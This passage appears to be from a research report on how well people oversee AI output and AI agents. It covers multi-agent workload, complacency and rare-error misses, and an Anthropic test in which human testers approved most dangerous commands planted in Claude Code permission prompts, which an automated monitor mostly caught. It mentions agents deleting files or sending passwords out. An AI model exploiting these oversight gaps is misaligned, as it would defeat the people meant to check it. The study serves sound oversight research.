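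Reviewers also voice their doubts to colleagues. Ju and Aral cite research on psychological safety, the shared belief that a team won't punish someone for admitting a mistake or raising an awkward point, and note that social conversation helps to build it. HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* describes researchers' concern that trust will erode when coworkers no longer need each other's help. A reviewer who barely knows the team may notice errors as well as ever but need to be more certain before raising them.

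Asking another AI may not replace talking to colleagues. Kelly Monahan, a workplace researcher and consultant, told Axios that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, whereas colleagues should challenge them. *At What Cost?* (2026) argues that if everyone on a software team works separately with an AI, the team may also lose its shared understanding of why it built a system as it did. People who don't know the reasons for a design are less likely to notice when the AI has broken it.

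The Procter & Gamble experiment comes closest to measuring a second check. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop, and the researchers compared that choice with the experts' ratings. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people and pairs with AI. The ideas were no closer in quality with AI, so similarity in quality should not have made the choice harder.

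Pairs with AI did no better than individuals with AI, which suggests that a colleague's presence is not enough if both people are relying on the machine. *The Cybernetic Teammate* offers two possible explanations: AI tends to affirm people's ideas where a colleague would object, and people may think less deeply about ideas they did not produce alone. But with about 120 pairs in each group, chance alone could produce a gap almost as large as this one. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. Picking the best of several good ideas is also a different task from noticing that one output is wrong.

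Juniors who talk to colleagues less could still ask them to check more work. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), based on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers, found that their questions to senior colleagues had shifted from how to do something to "is this correct?" If that pattern is common, AI is answering the routine questions, while colleagues still get the ones that matter most for oversight. This checking would still depend on juniors recognising when they need to ask.

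None of these studies measured whether people catch more AI errors when they can consult a colleague. An experimenter could plant errors in an AI's work, let half the reviewers message a coworker and compare how many errors each group caught, but no published experiment seems to have done this.

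## The workload of supervising several AI agents

A developer who once shared a project with colleagues can now split it among several AI agents. One agent builds a page, another fixes a bug and a third writes tests, while the developer answers their questions and checks their work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits, only 10.7% run one workflow at a time and 28.6% regularly oversee five or more agents, according to Vaughan's (2026) article on the same research, also called *The Shift to Agentic AI*.

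People often start a second agent because they are waiting for the first. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. One said that a task might take five seconds or an hour. Ten often watched the agent work, which sometimes let them catch a mistake, such as an agent looking in the wrong folder, but mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media.

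People who supervise several agents can attend to one while they wait for another, which keeps them busy rather than bored from having too little to do. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a developer said that with five or six agents running, they were nearly always answering questions or redirecting one of them.

### Four kinds of extra work

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers with plenty of experience running agents in parallel. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and all 14 said keeping several going took extra effort.

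Before the agents start, the developer has to divide the work so that no two agents change the same file, and tell each one what it needs to know. One developer who let agents' work overlap found that reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Switching between tasks also adds to the workload. Psychologists usually measure the effect of an interruption by how long it takes to resume the task, and Pu and colleagues cite research showing that switching is tiring even for people who choose to do it. Any agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so someone who turns to another task still has to monitor the first. The developers in Long's study often missed these moments and came back to find an agent waiting for an answer.

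The developers also had to rebuild the context of each task. One had forgotten what they had asked the first agent to do by the time they returned to it. Half of the developers kept written notes, and one said they read such notes instead of the code. This saves time, but a developer could easily miss an error that isn't in the notes.

People can also lose track of basic facts. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a scientist working with a team of agents at an X-ray facility. In one experiment, the scientist told the agents that nobody had collected any data yet, and the lead agent corrected the scientist by pointing to the files.

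Finally, supervisors have to judge work they didn't do. People who write code themselves know which parts were hard and which were guesses, but supervisors have to work this out when an agent writes it. Agents record their steps, but most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed found these records illegible. One said, "I basically trust it." This person could stop the agent but had no technical background, and so couldn't recognise when to do so.

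### How many agents fit into half an hour?

Suppose that each agent needs six minutes of review every half hour. Five agents then take up the whole half hour, which leaves no time for switching between them or for the person's own work. If T is the length of the cycle, r is the review time for each agent and s is the time it takes to get back into each task, the number of agents that fit is

N = T ÷ (r + s), rounded down.

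| Time to get back into each task | Total time per agent | Agents that fit into 30 minutes | Minutes left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 | 6 |
| 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 | 0 |

These times are illustrative, but they show how quickly small delays add up. A person who needs two minutes to get back into each task but keeps five agents running has only four minutes to review each one, a third less than the work needs, yet the usage log would show the same number of approvals as before.

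Even six minutes may be too short for a full check. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single task and an average reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading all the output would take more than 13 minutes, so a six-minute review would cover less than half of it.

Researchers who study people controlling several robots or drones call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out". A common formula divides the time a machine can work unattended by the time it needs from the operator, then adds one for the machine the operator is attending to. If an agent works alone for 24 minutes and then needs six minutes of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 24 ÷ 6 + 1 = 5. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that oversight gets worse when one operator has too much to supervise.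 It adds that greater autonomy can widen what each operator supervises and shorten the time they have to step in.

The limit on how many drones one person can supervise may not apply to AI agents doing office work. Drones on patrol do similar tasks, and a map can show where each one is. A lawyer's three agents may be working on unrelated contracts, with no comparable display to show that one of them has misread a clause.

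The formula also assumes that the agents take turns, but several may need help at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who checks in from time to time and answers one question per visit. If the person is available in a quarter of all periods, a single question takes four periods on average to answer. If four agents ask together and none finds the answer itself, the last one waits 16 periods on average.

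In simulations, coordinating the agents' questions centrally cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules. Agents under this system searched for more answers themselves when the person was busy. But in the model, the person's answers are always correct, however many questions they have already dealt with. The simulations can therefore show how a long queue delays the work, but not how it affects the person's judgement.

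No single number of agents will suit every job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number that an expert can reliably oversee as an open question that probably depends on the field and on how serious errors would be. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) found that developers' mental load depended more on the type of task than on any other aspect of their behaviour that it studied, even after accounting for AI use. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of one person doing the work of four roles with four agents. Its results were consistent with the idea that this arrangement works only if the agents take over enough routine work to make up for the switching.

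A firm can still limit each reviewer's workload and adjust the limit over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without such a rule, the reviewer has to handle the extra work, most likely by reading less.

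### More agents without more control

It is hard to measure how well people work with several agents. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI can do, found that its records of time spent on each task were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. When a developer spends an hour supervising three agents, that hour can't be assigned to a single task.

Long and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much people finished in a fixed time. They gave 16 developers two small software projects of six tasks each, with 20 minutes per project. For one project, the developers used ParallelPilot, which helps to plan the work, keeps a record of each agent and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. For the other, they used an ordinary coding assistant and could open as many sessions as they liked.

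| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |

The developers worked 63% faster with ParallelPilot, found it easier to keep track of the agents, and became comfortable with more of them. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

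The experiment also left out most of the checking, because the developers didn't have to review any code. They finished a task about every 2.2 minutes with ParallelPilot and every 3.7 minutes without it. In a real job, somebody would have to review the tasks at that faster rate. The experiment also can't show how tired developers would be after a full day, because its 16 participants worked for 20 minutes at a time.

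Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat that gives people more to think about while they wait for a single agent. It points out decisions the agent is making and suggests other directions. When 16 people did tasks with and without Sidecar, they felt less distracted with it, switched away from the task less often and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload. Some of that was effort spent interpreting the suggestions, but some was extra thought about the task, which they welcomed. A lower workload is therefore not always better for oversight, since people can lower it by thinking less about what the agent is doing.

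The X-ray study did count the agents' errors, but only those that somebody corrected. In three experiments, the scientist detected 12%, 12% and 26% of them. The scientist's share of all errors is unknown because the analysis left out any that everyone missed. The agents may also have caught many errors before the scientist had a chance to. The scientist mostly found problems that needed scientific judgement, often by looking at graphs, while the agents found problems in code and logs. Someone supervising a team like this might do better to check whether the results make sense than to read everything.

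### Eight months in a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI changed work at a US technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they were on site two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed more than 40 people. The company gave its employees broad access to generative AI, and the researchers concluded that this intensified the employees' work instead of reducing it.

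In an interview with Laura Counts, of the university's business school, Ye described three ways this happened. People took on tasks they would once have left to someone else or never attempted. They also sent prompts to the AI at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what had been breaks. And they kept more tasks going at once; some ran several agents while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

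When AI widens one person's job, a colleague may have more work to check. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that when people in other departments at one company started programming with AI, engineers there often had to coach them and review their code.

People enjoyed the momentum while they were working with AI, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this in his own work, writing in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* that he often has two or three projects running in parallel and gets a great deal done, but has almost no mental energy left after an hour or two.

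Ranganathan and Ye's results are preliminary and come from one company, with no comparison group. A growing technology firm might have become busier that year without AI, and its staff may be unusually keen to try new tools. Ye also warned that constant switching and less rest can impair judgement and increase errors. This is a plausible prediction about oversight, but the published account does not report how many errors people missed.

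### The "brain fry" survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for Boston Consulting Group's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, published in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI beyond their mental capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

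Supervising AI was the activity most strongly linked to strain. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight put in 14% more mental effort than others and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of other workers.

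These figures cannot show that supervising AI caused the fatigue, or that the fatigue caused the errors. BCG surveyed people at one point in time, and a demanding job could lead to heavy AI use, exhaustion and mistakes. The fatigue question also relied on respondents to judge whether AI was the cause. The errors were self-reported, so tired people may have made more of them or remembered more. The results also don't distinguish AI errors that people failed to catch from people's own mistakes.

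The survey is also the source of a claim that three AI tools are the most a person can handle. Self-reported productivity rose from one tool to two, peaked at three and fell beyond four. The figure happens to match the three sessions typical among Long's developers, but the number of tools doesn't show how many agents someone supervises, since one tool can run ten agents and a person may have five tools open without supervising any.

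The *Harvard Business Review* article found that burnout scores were 15% lower among people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks, but it found no such difference in mental fatigue. Burnout is a lasting emotional exhaustion with work, while "brain fry" is the more immediate strain of having too much to process. The same AI agents could therefore relieve someone of tedious work and still leave them too tired to check the results carefully. A firm that measured only burnout would miss this fatigue.

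## Why people check less when a machine is usually right

A rested reviewer with plenty of time and only one AI agent to check may still approve bad work, because the agent is nearly always right. People often call this complacency, and it has at least four possible causes. Attention fades over a long session. Rare errors are easy to miss, even for someone trying hard. People come to trust a machine that has usually been right. They also put in less effort when they know the work has already been checked once. A rest break might restore attention but would do little about misplaced trust, so a firm needs to know which cause it is dealing with.

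### Attention over a long session

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators kept watch. He built a device like a clock, with a pointer that moved in small steps about once a second and occasionally jumped twice as far. Participants watched it, usually for two hours, and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. Operators lost about 10% to 15% of their efficiency after half an hour, and the air force made their shifts much shorter.

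Mackworth's participants watched a pointer with no machine or colleague to rely on, so reliance on either can't explain why their performance declined. Someone who reviews AI outputs all afternoon may tire in the same way, however good the AI is. But reading a contract takes more thought than watching a pointer, and the extra thought could hold a reviewer's attention for longer or tire them sooner.

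### Rare errors are easier to miss

Better AI makes errors rarer, which makes each remaining error harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with people who searched images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that mammography specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers when cancer was as rare as it is in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. Very rare targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time,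 but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. Sensitivity stayed about the same, but the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, meaning people wanted much more evidence before they reported a target. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects. Most of the comparisons used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, similar to the 2% error rate in the earlier example of an agent with 500 outputs.

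It can be reasonable to demand stronger evidence before flagging an error when errors are rare. If the share of wrong outputs falls from half to 1%, the odds that a given output is wrong go from even to 99 to 1 against, so a person who wants to be right as often as possible should demand 99 times stronger evidence before flagging one. This becomes a problem when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as with cancer or a bad change to a payment system.

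When people learned after each search whether they had been right, the criterion rose by almost one standard deviation more than it did without feedback, probably because they kept hearing that they had been right to report nothing. Without feedback, the shift can reverse in some tasks. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier work in which people started to count more borderline cases as targets when real targets became rare. A reviewer who never hears about missed errors might therefore start to flag more borderline cases.

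### Bored checkers

People may also miss rare targets because searching for them is boring. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

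People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and their minds seemed to wander more when Ts were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, the rarity of Ts explained little about the misses beyond what mind wandering already explained. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity probably has some direct effect, because the margins between their models were often small and two decades of other research support such an effect.

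The explanation from Dewis and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the results of Caruso and colleagues. In the Dewis study, participants whose minds had wandered missed more Ts and raised more false alarms, which suggests a loss of sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no overall change in sensitivity. Feedback may account for some of the disagreement. Dewis and colleagues gave none, and the criterion shifts less without it, so other causes may explain more of the misses.

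If boredom causes some of the misses, people who find a search interesting should miss fewer targets, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they do. But its participants only had to search for letters until an online experiment ended, whereas people who monitor machines for a living have to come back the next day, and may grow more bored or learn to cope.

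### Trust in a reliable machine

Someone who has watched a machine succeed a thousand times has good reason to watch it less closely. This becomes automation complacency only when they check less than they should. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency as people giving less attention to whatever the machine is handling. Papers on AI agents, such as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), still cite that review.

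Attention can drop even when people seem to be checking. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Manzey and others in which people opened the information they needed to spot a machine's error but still missed the error, and afterwards didn't know what the information had been. In a study of airline pilots, most looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

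Complacency differs from automation bias, which is a tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. A complacent inspector overlooks a crack that the machine failed to mark, while an inspector with automation bias sees that a part is sound but rejects it because the machine marked a crack. Trust can lead to both mistakes, but experiments usually test only one.

### When someone has already checked

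Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Cymek and colleagues cite research showing that it gets worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a teammate performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions can apply to a person who rechecks an AI's work.

People also check less when a human partner is usually right. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often, and they missed more defects than people who worked alone.

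In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students inspect 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, which took about 90 minutes. The images were blurry except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 had no mark.

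Participants who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (about 85%), while those who worked after the robot found 3.3 (about 66%). Both groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered around nine-tenths of it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that participants in the robot group kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. A firm that monitored only how long its inspectors spent on each board would have missed the difference in detection.

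The experiment does not isolate social loafing, because the groups differed in other ways that could each have lowered the robot group's catch rate. The robot group had seen 240 images in a row without an unmarked defect, so its members had more reason to trust the robot, and the defects they needed to find were much rarer. People working alone had to find 24 defects in every 80 images, which also gave them more practice.

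The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. The test statistic of −1.83 gives a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the robot helped. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis found no drop in performance when people worked with a robot to pack cotton balls into gift bags, although they tended to report less effort.

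### When checking is worth a worker's time

People may also check less because it makes sense for them. A check takes time every time, but it only helps when there is an error and the worker catches it. For the worker, checking is worthwhile if

error rate × catch rate × the worker's own cost of a missed error > the cost of a check

Suppose, for illustration, that a worker's check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each missed error later takes the worker 60 minutes to repair and explain.

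| Share of outputs that are wrong | Time a check saves on average | Time a check takes | Is checking worthwhile for the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 4.2% | 2.0 minutes | 2 minutes | Makes no difference |
| 2% | 1.0 minute | 2 minutes | No |
| 1% | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

At an error rate of 1%, a worker who checks 100 outputs spends 200 minutes to save 48. But if the firm loses 600 minutes to each missed error, each check saves it 4.8 minutes on average, more than twice the two minutes the check takes. The worker bears only a tenth of the firm's loss, so skipping the check isn't a sign of bias or laziness.

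Workers also have to correct the errors they catch. If each correction takes 20 minutes, catching an error saves 40 minutes instead of 60. Even at an error rate of 5%, a check then saves only 1.6 minutes, less than the two minutes it takes. Boredom can also discourage checking. If two minutes of tedious reading feels like three minutes of ordinary work, the worker has no reason to check at 5%, even if corrections take no time. Workers could therefore check less as a job becomes duller, even if they can still spot errors just as well.

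The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. People face a similar choice many times a day with approval prompts, in which an AI agent asks permission before it acts.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build this reasoning into a fuller model. Workers choose whether to do a task themselves or give it to an AI, and if they give it to the AI, how hard to check the result. More careful checking finds more errors, but each extra bit of effort finds fewer than the last. For the worker, checking is worth

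error rate × chance of detection × (gain from a successful correction − cost of redoing the task) − cost of checking

In this model, a tiny difference in the ability to find the AI's errors can lead one worker to do the whole task by hand and another to hand it over to the AI. People who are good at checking can become more valuable to the firm with AI, while others delegate too much and become less valuable, even if the share of tasks done correctly goes up. Improving the AI can make this worse for some workers. The model doesn't include boredom, fatigue or excessive trust, so these effects could appear even among workers with excellent morale.

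### When a better machine lets more errors through

Suppose a firm replaces an AI that gets 5% of outputs wrong with one that gets 2% wrong. Reviewers caught 80% of the old AI's errors, so 10 errors got through per 1,000 outputs. If they relax and catch only 20% of the new AI's errors, 16 get through. Reviewers would have to catch more than half of the new AI's errors for fewer to get through than before.

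According to the checking formula and the figures in the table, a worker has no reason to check once the AI's error rate falls below about 4.2%, and if nobody checks, every error gets through. A new AI with an error rate between 1% and 4.2% would then produce worse results than the old AI with checks, while one with an error rate below 1% would produce better results even without them.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a recruitment experiment by Dell'Acqua from before the spread of ChatGPT, tested a similar idea. The paper models a recruiter who can always make the right decision by working hard, but who relies on the AI whenever its signal seems clear enough. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they always work hard, or with a perfect AI, because hard work isn't needed. Mistakes happen when the AI is good enough to rely on but still sometimes wrong.

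To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and pick out candidates who were good at maths. The CVs came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions, and told those with AI how accurate their version was. The first 12 CVs were for practice. The table gives estimates for the other 32, excluding the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

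| Help from AI | Recruiters' decisions that were right | How often they followed the AI | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | no advice | 20.2 |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| AI that is almost always right | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 60% longer on each CV than those with the 85% version, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But their accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The paper's claim that better AI led to worse decisions depends on a second measure that also counted how confident recruiters were. The difference on that measure was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

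The table shows that recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, although a popular account of the experiment in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says they did worse. Collins (2024) quotes that account in *Human-AI collaboration* and raises a more basic objection. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters who reviewed its advice made the results about 11 points worse. They must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. People who are less accurate than the AI might not have improved the results by working more carefully.

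Collins also points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Dell'Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have influenced how hard people worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time. Nobody seems to have published a replication that would settle either question.

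### Radiologists who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists of every level did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In a 2026 experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 invented cases, each with a risk estimate that either agreed or disagreed with the experts' view.

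| Study and readers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman, early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman, advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong advice also misled beginners in the new experiment. For cancers, early-stage trainees recommended the right next step 92% of the time with good advice and 48% with bad advice. Advanced trainees were almost unaffected, whereas Dratsch's very experienced radiologists lost nearly half their accuracy. But the tasks were very different. The trainees read written descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves, so they didn't have to decide what they were seeing. Many of the wrong estimates were also 33 to 80 percentage points away from the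 experts' view, which may have made them easy for a trained person to reject.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that experience protected people. Nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable when they worked without AI but only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Here, trust in the AI led to more false alarms rather than more missed aneurysms.

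Neither experiment reproduces a job in which the AI is nearly always right. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the practice set were wrong, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made half of their estimates misleading. People might be more suspicious of advice that is wrong this often, or they might trust a wrong suggestion even more when errors are rare.

Outside medicine, the effects in 2026 studies are smaller. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task. Participants made their own choice, saw advice and could then change their minds. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the study doesn't show why they switched less often.

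In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its answer was right. When its answer was wrong, their accuracy did not fall and may have risen slightly. Wrong AI answers therefore don't always make people less accurate, at least on questions where the AI has low confidence.

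Accountability may help too. Dratsch told the radiological society RSNA that automation bias can decrease if people feel responsible for their own decisions. In the formula, this would increase the worker's own loss from a missed error. But all of Cymek's participants said they felt responsible, and those who worked after the robot still missed more defects.

### Better cancer detection in Sweden

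The largest trial of people working with AI to find rare targets had a much better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women who attended breast screening in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half to AI-supported screening and half to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every scan.

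Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The screening system as a whole therefore became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, rather than just flagging more scans (d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0). In extremely dense breasts, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

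Unlike the robot in the circuit-board experiment, the AI in this trial first sorted the scans, sending those with a higher risk of cancer to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The sorting saved them work on scans that were probably normal and concentrated cancers in the group that two radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a higher proportion of cancers may unconsciously change how readily radiologists report one. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so this could have helped the radiologists find cancers.

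The Swedish trial also measured how many cancers radiologists and AI found together, whereas Cymek and Dratsch measured what people do when the machine is wrong. People can get worse at catching the AI's mistakes even as overall detection improves. If the AI marked 75% of cancers, and radiologists confirmed 95% of those but found only 40% of the rest, together they would detect about 81% of all cancers. That is better than the Swedish radiologists did without AI, even though the radiologists in this example would miss most of the cancers that the AI missed.

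Such misses were most likely in the scans that went to a single radiologist, because those scans contained fewer cancers than an ordinary pile and no second person checked them. If this had caused serious harm, more women would have discovered a cancer between screenings. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be chance, but the results make it unlikely that using AI raised the rate by more than about 18%.

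## Approving AI agents' actions and reviewing their code

A programmer can check an AI agent before it acts, by answering an approval prompt, or afterwards, by reading the code it wrote. Neither check can replace the other, because an agent can delete files or send a password to an outside website without leaving a trace in the finished code. A programmer who approves every step may also still miss a flaw in the result.

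### What a programmer sees

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Approval prompts often give people little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and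 in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few cases had both problems).

Some users turn off permission prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people can lose a careful habit without noticing.

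Usage data suggest that many people avoid approval prompts where they can. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested how well people use these prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave them to auto mode, an automated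 check that uses a language model to judge each action.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the automated check stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped only 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
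|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The automated check alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about half a percentage point.

People added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the automated check. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that it also stopped, but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some harmful commands may have been hard for both people and the check to detect.

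The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fading attention and growing trust could each explain this drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, some of the difference would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

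Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue from the session also cannot explain most of the misses. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or they may not have understood the commands or cared what happened in a test environment.

### Would people be more careful at work?

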